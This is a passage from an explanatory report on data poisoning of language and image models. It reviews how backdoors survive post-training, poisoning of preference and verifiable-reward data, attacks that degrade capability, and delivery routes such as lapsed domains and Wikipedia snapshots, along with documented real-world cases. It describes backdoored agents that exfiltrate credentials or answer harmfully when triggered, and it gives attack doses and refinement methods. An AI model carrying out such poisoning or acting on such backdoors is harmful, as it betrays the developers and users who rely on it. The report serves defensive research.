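Neither Souly and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included reinforcement learning, which is now a main way to teach models to reason and use tools. Hu and colleagues added it in October 2026. They put each poisoned model through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

The backdoor was hardly visible right after pretraining, because the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives tasks and issues commands. After fine-tuning taught it the format, the agent began to run the attacker's command. In this case, a developer who tested the base model would have underestimated the danger.

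Zhan and colleagues studied a different case, where a developer builds an agent from another company's model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. A comment in code triggered the agent to run a command that sent login credentials to an outsider. Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on successful software tasks and trained them for 150 steps with reinforcement learning. The table compares these results with those of Hu and colleagues.

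| Model and backdoor | Attempts per prompt | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, natural trigger | 32 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 32 | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion | 1 | 8% | not used | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion | 1 | 20% | not used | 20% |
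| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion | 1 | 7% | not used | 8% |

The percentages in the two studies are closer than they look. An agent with an independent 8% chance of running the command on each attempt would run it at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of prompts. Comparing training stages within each study is more informative. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in the models Zhan and colleagues tested, but reinforcement learning made little difference in either study.

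A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards or penalises only what a model does during training. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model doesn't show the planted behaviour and so isn't penalised for it. Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found the same pattern in web and customer-service agents, whose ordinary performance improved under reinforcement learning while attack success stayed almost unchanged.

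Reinforcement learning may sometimes strengthen a backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger as early as possible in a task, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning. The difference is only six test cases out of 100, and the researchers do not know whether it would recur. The model was also unusual because its score on a software benchmark fell from 33.7% to 6.7% when the backdoor was inserted, and reinforcement learning did not restore its ability. A developer who knew the original score would notice the loss.

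An attacker who controls the supplied model, unlike one who only publishes web pages, can also refine it before release so that the attack better survives later training. Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model and raised the attack success rate after all later training from 20% to 76%.

### Poison in post-training data

An attacker who can reach the post-training data faces fewer later stages that could remove the effect. After studying poisoned fine-tuning examples, researchers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

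Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who preferred harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 conversations) reduced the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, so it favoured the harmful answer more often than not. The finished chatbots, which had up to 13 billion parameters, acquired the backdoor reliably only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100 conversations) were poisoned. Weaker attacks did not reliably carry over from the reward model to the chatbot because the annotator could not choose what the language model wrote during reinforcement learning. Less poison was enough if training lasted longer or the attack concerned only one harmful topic.

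*Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports a similar order of magnitude for a subtler attack, which makes a reward model favour answers that mention a chosen person, company or other entity. Between 1,000 and 2,000 poisoned comparisons were enough, depending on the dataset.

DPO has no separate reward model, which removes one of the obstacles that Rando and Tramèr identified. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to make the model respond harmfully to a trigger, compared with the 3–4% that the paper reports for earlier work. Part of the reduction came from poisoning the most influential examples instead of a random selection.

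Newer reasoning models learn largely from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor through this kind of training without changing the checking program, although such training seems harder to corrupt because no human opinion is involved. They added 200 poisoned problems to sets of 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming problems, an average of about 2%, and trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

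Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 14% of the harmful test requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to 69% when the trigger was present, while models trained only on clean problems stayed close to their original rates. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks was about the same with and without the poison, so a developer watching those scores would have seen nothing wrong. Among the three Qwen2.5 models, the larger ones were somewhat less affected, contrary to the trend in several of the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments. Guo and colleagues also claim that 200 examples are enough for a dataset of any size, but their three datasets are too similar in size to establish this.

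### What a decisive experiment would need

No published result shows whether 250 documents on the web could leave a working backdoor in a commercial model. Souly and colleagues measured the effect of that dose before post-training. Zhang and colleagues included post-training, but they trained their largest model on only about 14 tokens per parameter, fewer than the Chinchilla-optimal 20. Hubinger and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining. Hu and colleagues came closest, but their smaller doses left only a very weak backdoor.

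A decisive experiment would plant backdoors in pretraining at several model sizes, keep the number of poisoned documents fixed as the clean data grew, and repeat every condition with different random seeds. It would follow each model, and a clean model of the same size for comparison, through midtraining, fine-tuning, preference training and a long period of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Measuring how often the backdoor works after every stage, with single and repeated attempts, would show when it fades or first becomes visible.

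The behaviours tested should also include at least one that safety training is meant to reduce, such as giving harmful answers, and one that it doesn't target. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command and leave open whether more flexible behaviour, such as adding security flaws suited to whatever code an agent is editing, would last as long. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists the related question of whether a defender who trains the model last can remove a hidden loyalty without knowing its trigger.

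Compute is the main obstacle to testing whether backdoors persist at commercial scale. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 70 billion parameters would take about 5.9 × 10²³, about 245 times as much, and each combination of poisoning dose and random seed would need its own run. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs less compute, in which developers deliberately include harmless backdoors at different poisoning rates in their own large training runs. They could then check which backdoors still worked in the finished model. A single run would not provide a clean model for comparison, but developers could test persistence at commercial scale without training another model.

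## Can poisoned data make a model less capable overall?

Sabotage has to change how a model handles ordinary inputs, which clean training data also cover, while a backdoor only has to change how it responds to a rare trigger. Almost no clean data will counteract a few hundred poisoned documents about that trigger. If the same number of poisoned documents covered an ordinary subject, they would have to counteract everything else the developer has collected on it.

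### Why ordinary inputs are harder to corrupt

Imagine a learner that gives each answer as often as it met that answer in training. If c clean documents give the right answer to a question and p poisoned documents give a wrong one, the learner is wrong with probability

p / (p + c)

Suppose 10,000 clean documents give Canberra as the capital of Australia and 250 poisoned ones give Sydney. The learner then outputs Sydney about 2.4% of the time. With 100,000 clean documents, this falls to 0.25%. But if the question includes a phrase that appears only in the poisoned documents, the answer depends only on those documents, however much other text the developer adds.

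To make this learner wrong about a subject half the time, an attacker needs as many poisoned documents on that subject as there are clean ones. Doing this for every subject means the number of poisoned documents must grow in proportion to the whole training set. Souly and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents, but that result would not apply here.

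Unlike this learner, real networks apply what they learn about one subject to related ones, so poison may spread beyond its target. They can also use context, which may help the developer. If the poisoned documents share a recognisable style, a network can learn to expect falsehoods in that style and still predict accurate text elsewhere. The calculation is therefore a starting point, and experiments are needed to measure how far real models depart from it.

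### Early results on classifiers

Older research mostly concerned classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how much damage the best possible attack could do to a simple classifier if the defender filters the training data first. In their set-up, the attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and adds poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean ones. The defender deletes outliers, examples unusually far from the centre of their category, and trains on the rest.

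They calculated an approximate ceiling on the classifier's loss. For any setting of the classifier's weights, the ceiling is

average loss on clean data + ε × largest loss on any example that passes the filter

The defender then looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible. An attacker can raise the ceiling by adding more examples or finding ones that do more harm but still pass the filter. Without a filter, even one extreme example can sometimes change a classifier arbitrarily, just as one very large number can distort an average.

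Steinhardt and colleagues tested attacks on two image datasets and a set of film reviews from IMDB. They first gave the defender an idealised filter based on the true centre of each category, which nobody could build in practice. They later tested the image classifiers with a realistic filter that estimated the centres from the poisoned data.

| Task | Poison added | Error without poison | Error with idealised filter | Error with realistic filter |
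|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the digits 1 and 7 apart | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Telling dogs from fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| Telling positive from negative reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

The review classifier trained on 25,000 reviews, and 750 poisoned ones were enough to nearly double its error, even with the idealised filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the reviews' 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which left the attacker many ways to write something harmful that looked normal. The two image categories, by contrast, were well separated, and the idealised filter left the attacker little room between them.

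The result gives only a rough indication for language models. The classifiers were linear, so they learned little more than a weight for each feature. The mathematical ceiling depends on convexity, a property that prevents training from getting stuck at a poor solution, and neural networks don't have it. The attacker also knew the entire training set, which was fixed, and tailored every poisoned review to it.

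### Repeated text can halve a model's effective size

Training on repeated text can greatly reduce a language model's general ability, even if the text contains no falsehoods. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, studied what happens when a developer fails to remove duplicates from the training data. They trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens were unique text and the other 10% were a small sample repeated many times.

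Repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform only about as well as one with 400 million. Training the smaller model on the same number of tokens takes half the compute, so the repetition wasted about half the compute used to train the larger one.

This is far more than the developer would have lost by leaving the 10% out. Hernandez and colleagues explain it with a rough calculation. An 800-million-parameter model has a typical loss of 2.0 per token, against 2.2 for a model half the size, while text that a model has memorised has a loss of zero. If the larger model gives up enough capacity to memorise the repeated tenth, and performs like the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

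0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

That is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse at every text it has not seen before.

Repeated data did the most damage at an intermediate number of repetitions, which varied with the size of the model. When a large sample appeared only a few times, the model could not memorise it and lost little performance. A tiny sample repeated thousands of times was so easy to memorise that it took up hardly any capacity. With 1,220 repetitions, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, whereas a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repetitions, the damage was greatest at around a billion parameters.

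The overall loss understated the harm to some abilities. When repeated text made up 3% of the tokens, the overall loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. But the model did as badly as one with a third of the parameters at copying a passage that had already appeared several times in its input. Hernandez and colleagues traced part of this to damaged "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it in the same way.

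Later training repaired much of the damage from repeated data. One 800-million-parameter model, pretrained with half its tokens repeated, performed like a model with 80 million parameters. After fine-tuning on Python code, it performed like one with about 500 million.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* updates part of this account for developers who run short of text and train on all of it more than once.

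 The 2026 paper starts from the standard formula for a model's loss,

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to real training runs. If repeated tokens were as good as new ones, the formula would still predict the loss. In fact the loss was higher than predicted, and the gap grew faster than the number of repetitions. It grew fastest for larger models and smaller collections of unique text. Repeated tokens still taught the models something, but the models also overfitted, meaning that they learned the particular text at the expense of text in general.

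Neither study examined a deliberate attack, and an outsider would find it hard to turn the results into one. In the 800-million-parameter case, the repeated text filled 10 billion of the 100 billion training tokens, and developers routinely remove duplicates. An insider who controls how often each source appears in training would find it easier, but anyone who measured the loss on the repeated text would see that it was unusually low.

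### Medical falsehoods that benchmarks missed

Damaging a model's knowledge of a single subject takes much less poison. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues added AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

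The attack used no trigger, so the poison had to compete with clean text, but only with the Pile's text about vaccines, which is a very small part of the dataset. The falsehoods therefore made up a much larger share of the vaccine text than of the training set, which fits the simple learner described above.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. These benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, and a model can answer nearly all of them correctly while repeating false claims about vaccines. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on poisoned medical data, its scores on three medical benchmarks were broadly similar to the clean version's, although some fell by up to 6.5 points.

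Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead of its test scores. Their method extracts medical claims from an answer and looks for them in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It flags any claim with no match as potentially harmful. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, a summary on a health-management website, recommends such graphs because they let people verify answers independently of the model.

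The method caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five warnings was a false alarm. The screening does not change the model, and it protects users only where a reliable database exists, which is easier to arrange for drug treatments than for history or software design.

The experiment measured harm at a low dose in one training set, so it cannot show whether the harm depends on the number of articles or their share of the data. If it depends on the share, a training set of two trillion tokens would need 40,000 such articles for the same effect, whereas 2,000 would still be enough if it depends on the number. The simple learner suggests that the answer depends on how much of the added clean text is about vaccines.

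### Image generators, one concept at a time

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used one tool to test both narrow and general damage in models that generate images from written descriptions. These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, so earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need millions of poisoned ones. In classifiers, general damage had typically required poisoning about 20% of the training data.

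Shan and colleagues pointed out that few of those images concern any one concept, a property they called "concept sparsity". In a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the concepts they examined each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. An attacker who wants to spoil a model's pictures of dogs therefore has to outweigh only the clean pictures of dogs and closely related things.

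Nightshade makes small changes to ordinary pictures so that a person sees nothing wrong but a model associates them with something else. About 100 such pictures made Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open image generator at the time, draw the wrong thing when prompted for the poisoned concept. Pictures with plainly mismatched captions also worked, but it took 750 to 1,000 of them. In most of these tests, the researchers updated an existing model with 100,000 clean images plus the poison.

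More clean data protected the model if the data concerned the targeted concept. In a model trained from scratch on a million images, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success rose linearly with the number of clean pictures related to the target, and averaged about 2% of that number. So for an ordinary concept without a trigger, the share of poisoned pictures mattered, as the simple learner predicts. The share needed was far below half because Shan and colleagues designed the poisoned pictures to pull the model consistently in one direction, whereas natural pictures of a subject vary widely and partly cancel each other out.

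The damage spread to related concepts. After training on 200 poisoned pictures of one concept, the model failed on 94% of attempts at the most closely related ones, such as "puppy" for "dog". For distant concepts it failed 5% of the time, which is within the range for clean models (up to 8%). Even after training on another 200,000 clean images, a model poisoned with 500 pictures failed 84% of the time.

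Shan and colleagues tested whether many narrow attacks would add up to general damage by poisoning a growing number of randomly chosen concepts, using 100 pictures per concept. They measured how well the model's images matched their descriptions (the alignment score, where higher is better) and how far the images differed statistically from real ones (the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, where lower is better).

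| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned pictures | Share of the update data | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| A model that produces random noise | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, the model scored worse than an image generator from 2017, and it drew even unpoisoned concepts poorly. The model trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned concepts for similar damage. At 100 images per concept, that is 50,000 poisoned images alongside a million clean ones, or just under 5% of the training images.

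*Nightshade* describes 250 attacks as a "moderate number", which is fair if many artists each poison one concept. But the poisoned pictures make up a large share of the training data. Ruining the model in general took 250 times as many pictures as ruining one concept. The developer of an updated model would also notice the failure at once and could return to the previous version, an option Shan and colleagues mention. Someone training from scratch has no earlier version and would lose the whole run.

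### Models trained on the output of other models

AI-generated text now fills much of the web, and some researchers have warned that it could unintentionally degrade future models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations.

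When each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, it loses a little of the variety in that output. For example, a program might fit a bell curve to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the curve, fit another curve to those, and so on. Rare values are often missing from the sample, so the curve's variance shrinks by an average of 1% each round. After 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variance remains on average. Shumailov and colleagues call this process "model collapse". In their language models, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28 when every generation trained only on the previous one's output. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

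Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that replacing all the old data is unrealistic, because developers add new text to what they already have. They compared the two practices in small language models, image models and a mathematical model based on linear regression. In the mathematical model, the error after k generations is k times the original error if each generation replaces the data. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

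1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

times the original, which never exceeds about 1.64. The language models behaved in the same way, with the loss rising under replacement and staying roughly stable under accumulation.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, is less reassuring. It shows that, for a regression problem, even 1% synthetic data can eventually stop a larger training set from improving the model. The averaging learner has the same limit. If a fixed share of its data is wrong in the same direction, adding more of the same mixture makes its estimate more precise but not more accurate. But "collapse" here means that the model stops improving, which is much milder than producing nonsense.

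These experiments are mostly discouraging for a saboteur. The severe cases require the developer to discard real data, which no outsider can bring about. The milder ones require the amount of synthetic text to grow as fast as the developer's whole dataset. Developers also deliberately train on synthetic data that they have checked, so the harm comes from unselected output rather than from machine-written text in general.

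### Outputs designed to be bad training data

A developer whose model others copy by distillation has more control over the training data than an ordinary poisoner. The copier trains a "student" model on the answers of the developer's stronger "teacher" model, so all of that data comes from the developer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) uses this control to make a model's answers less useful to copiers while keeping them useful to customers.

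A language model normally picks each token according to the probabilities it has calculated. Antidistillation sampling also factors in an estimate of how much training on each candidate token would harm a student model. The owner cannot see the copier's student, so the estimate comes from a substitute model. A single setting controls how much weight the estimate gets. If it is too low, the student learns normally, and if it is too high, the teacher's own answers get worse.

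Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems. Students trained on the altered reasoning did markedly worse than students trained on ordinary reasoning from a teacher of similar accuracy. *DOGe* (2025) pursued the same aim by retraining the teacher's last layer, which builds the protection into the model and requires no extra computation for each token. It also reported severe performance losses in the students and little or none in the teacher.

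This damage is general within a subject and needs no trigger. It works because there is little or no clean data to offset the poison, and that dependence also limits it. The student loses what it would have gained from copying, but its developer can still train it on other text, mix in answers from other models, or discard reasoning that leads to a wrong result. The method therefore does more to deny a rival a shortcut than to weaken the rival's own research.

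### What general damage would cost

The experiments differ too much for an exact price, but the gap between narrow and general damage is wide in all of them.

| Result | Amount of poison or repeated data | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful answers about vaccines (Futurism, on Alber and colleagues) | 1 million tokens | 0.001% |
| One concept spoiled in an image generator (Shan and colleagues) | 100 pictures | 0.1% of an update |
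| Review classifier's error nearly doubled (Steinhardt and colleagues) | 750 reviews | 3% |
| Image generator ruined, trained from scratch (Shan and colleagues) | 50,000 pictures | 5% |
| Language model's effective size halved (Hernandez and colleagues) | 10 billion tokens | 10% |
| Image generator ruined by an update (Shan and colleagues) | 25,000 pictures | 20% |

General damage required poisoning between 3% and 20% of the data, while narrow damage required 0.1% or less. For a language model trained on ten trillion tokens, even 1% would be 100 billion tokens. At the average document length that Souly and colleagues used, that is about 60 million documents, compared with the 250 that were enough for their backdoor. A state could generate that much text, but getting it past a developer's filters unnoticed would be harder.

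These percentages come from small models and from methods not optimised for damaging a language model, so a better attack might need less poisoned data. No one has published an experiment that poisons pretraining data to lower the general ability of large language models of several sizes, which would show whether the damage depends on the number or the share of poisoned documents. One reason is that most researchers define a successful attack differently. Fendley and colleagues write in their review that a compromised model should closely match the original on clean inputs, which excludes attacks meant to lower general ability. They also note that nearly all researchers add or alter text, and that almost none have studied deleting it. An insider could weaken a model by removing good data, which would leave no poisoned document to find.

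There has also been little demand for such research. Banerjee and Aarne thought sabotage was unlikely given AI capabilities at the time, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build artificial general intelligence and AI did not yet play a key role in weapons development. They expected the incentive for sabotage to grow as AI became more important to the military. They also judged that performance monitoring and benchmarks would reveal a general loss of capability fairly easily.

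A saboteur might do better to aim between these extremes, at one valuable skill such as writing a particular kind of scientific software. If clean text on the subject is scarce, the results for vaccines and image concepts suggest that the poison would need to make up only a small part of the whole training set, and general benchmarks might not show the loss. Nobody has measured how much poison it would take to weaken a skill of that breadth.

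## How could poisoned data reach a training set, and has it happened?

Almost every experiment on data poisoning starts with the poisoned data already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that hundreds of earlier papers had studied what poisoned data does, how to hide it and how to defend against it, but had assumed that an attacker could get it into the training set.

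### Six routes and the access they need

Attackers need the least access to poison public web pages and code repositories, because web crawlers, which copy pages in bulk, may collect whatever people publish there. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected this way.

Reference sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, are almost as open, but volunteers watch for vandalism. Developers value these sites for their quality and rely on them heavily. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile.

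Hired data workers, who write example answers and rate a model's outputs, have access to post-training data that outsiders never see, but each worker normally handles only a small part of it. Rando and Tramèr's simulated annotator had to poison about 5% of the output comparisons to plant a reliable backdoor, so a real annotator would need an unusually large share of the work or help from colleagues.

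Someone who controls a shared dataset can reach every developer who downloads it. Popularity does not prove that anyone has checked the contents. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The case did not involve poisoned training data, but developers trust shared datasets much as they trust shared models.

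Developers also train on text that other models have generated. To exploit this, an attacker must either control the generating model or persuade developers to use a dataset made with it. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, researchers generated ordinary instruction-and-answer examples that carried a hidden preference, such as for Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every example that mentioned the favoured subject. Models from several developers, including GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3, still acquired the preference when fine-tuned on the rest.

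Insiders have the most access because they can reach the data after it has been filtered. An outsider can gain the same access with stolen credentials, as Chinese intelligence officers do in a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne. The best-known accusation against an insider, at the Chinese company ByteDance, was of interfering with training jobs, not poisoning data.

### What an outsider could have done in 2022

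Large image datasets often consist only of captions and web addresses, because storing and redistributing the pictures would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. If a domain name has lapsed since the maintainer compiled the list, anyone who buys it can choose what the user receives. Carlini and colleagues called this "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

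"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" compared the price of lapsed domains with the number of dataset images each had hosted. About $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million captioned images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of compilation, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

This kind of attack works only on people who download the data after the domain changes hands. To find out how many did, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, recorded the requests, and answered every one with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

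They tested such an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) without changing the captions made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, through the periodic snapshots of its articles that developers train on. Editors undo many malicious changes within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then preserves them. The timing of the snapshots was predictable, and Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have gotten malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep any real attack far below these figures.

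If the affected articles were of average length and entirely false, they would make up 6.5% of Wikipedia's 1.5% share of the Pile, or about 0.1% of the whole dataset. That matches the poisoning rate Zhang and colleagues assumed in their 2024 experiments. A backdoor that needs 250 documents would require far less poisoned text, since 250 articles are under 0.005% of English Wikipedia.

### Which weaknesses developers have fixed

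The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. In the 2024 version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues reported that the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, had published hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool.

Resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its hash, so the check also discards a great deal of harmless data, which may discourage people from using it. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no image hashes.

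For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested saving articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while editors reviewed it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report that the procedure changed. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to review them.

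### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks of this kind are already happening, and cite the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. They state as fact that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in it by placing text in public code repositories. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post Pliny co-wrote for 0DIN, a programme that pays people to find weaknesses in AI systems.

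For months, Pliny the Liberator had maintained a public collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions. According to the post, R1 dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny and his jailbreaks, even without web access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have trained on the collection.

They did not examine DeepSeek's training data and had no version of R1 trained without the collection. R1 may well have been trained on the collection, but it could also have learned about Pliny from the many other people who discussed him online, or it may have been easy to jailbreak with any similar request. Trying the same prompt with an invented name would have helped separate these explanations, but the post describes no such test. It also doesn't establish that Pliny published the collection to influence R1 rather than to share it with other users.

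Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max around the same time. According to The Stack, he said the model's search tool had retrieved text he had put online months earlier. An attack through search changes one answer but not the model's weights, so it is not data poisoning.

Lakera, a security company, retells the R1 story with prompts hidden in code comments, a detail missing from the original post. The only documented fact is that one prompt worked on one model. It is plausible that training on planted text caused this, but that is still a guess.

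### The Pravda network

There is better evidence that training data has included text planted by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of an open language model, reports that the network has over 190 websites and produced 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. Investigators suspect that the articles are meant more for AI systems than for human readers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

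In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten major chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's arguments about a third of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, disputes this. It criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as false. In the article's own test in April 2025, 13 prompts put to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok produced 416 answers, of which only 21 (5%) supported the disinformation. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

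The citations came in response to narrow questions about claims that mainstream media had barely covered. The article therefore attributes the citations to "data voids", subjects with so little reliable information that a search returns whatever is available. It argues that successful grooming would also have affected answers to broad questions.

That expectation may be too strict, because poison works best where clean text is scarce, as it is for those narrow questions. An article in the online journal Riddle likewise finds the two sets of results compatible, because propaganda works well where other information is missing.

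Neither test shows whether training was responsible. A chatbot connected to a search engine can repeat a page it retrieved seconds earlier, and a citation to the page suggests that it did. A short delay between publication and repetition also points to search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier describes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his website and found leading chatbots repeating the story within 24 hours. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the story through live search, because developers do not retrain and release a model in a day.

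Telling the two apart requires looking at the training data or testing a model with search turned off. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined Common Crawl and found material from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. When prompted, a major open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) sometimes reproduced such content almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised the text, although it could have learned the same wording from another site. It doesn't show that the model repeats the claims in ordinary conversation.

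Propaganda can also enter training sets through sites that developers trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Editors who rely on a linked article may copy its claims into Wikipedia, though the link alone does not add the article to a training set.

### Poison Fountain and the protest movement

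Tools such as Nightshade have let artists poison image generators for some years. A campaign called Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, targets language models. According to Futurism, its organisers want AI companies' crawlers to collect data that will damage the models trained on it. Red Hot Cyber, citing *The Register*, describes five participants, some employed by major AI companies, who ask website owners to direct crawlers to faulty text and code.

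The group was encouraged by the 250-document result that Anthropic announced in October 2025. But that result concerned a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, which has taken far more poisoned data in experiments. There is no public evidence that the campaign's material has entered a training set or weakened a model.

The movement's most visible success came through search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz* reports that members post invented news almost daily and that DuckDuckGo uses models from outside suppliers such as Google and OpenAI. A search summary can pick up a recent Reddit post without any change to those models.

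Misleading an AI system through search takes very little text. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* describes a Cornell University study from June 2026 in which 13 words on a user-edited site could be enough to make AI research agents repeat spam fairly consistently. This works only while the text is online and the search engine returns it to the agent, whereas the effects of poisoned training data would stay in the model's weights.

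### Why the lack of confirmed cases proves little

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023. They looked for signs of one in CC3M and LAION-400M by searching for domains that had changed both owner and content. The only suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a speculator who had replaced the pictures with advertisements, and they found nothing malicious in LAION-400M. But they could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains in LAION-400M that hosted altered images, and the search would have missed any attack that did not involve buying a domain.

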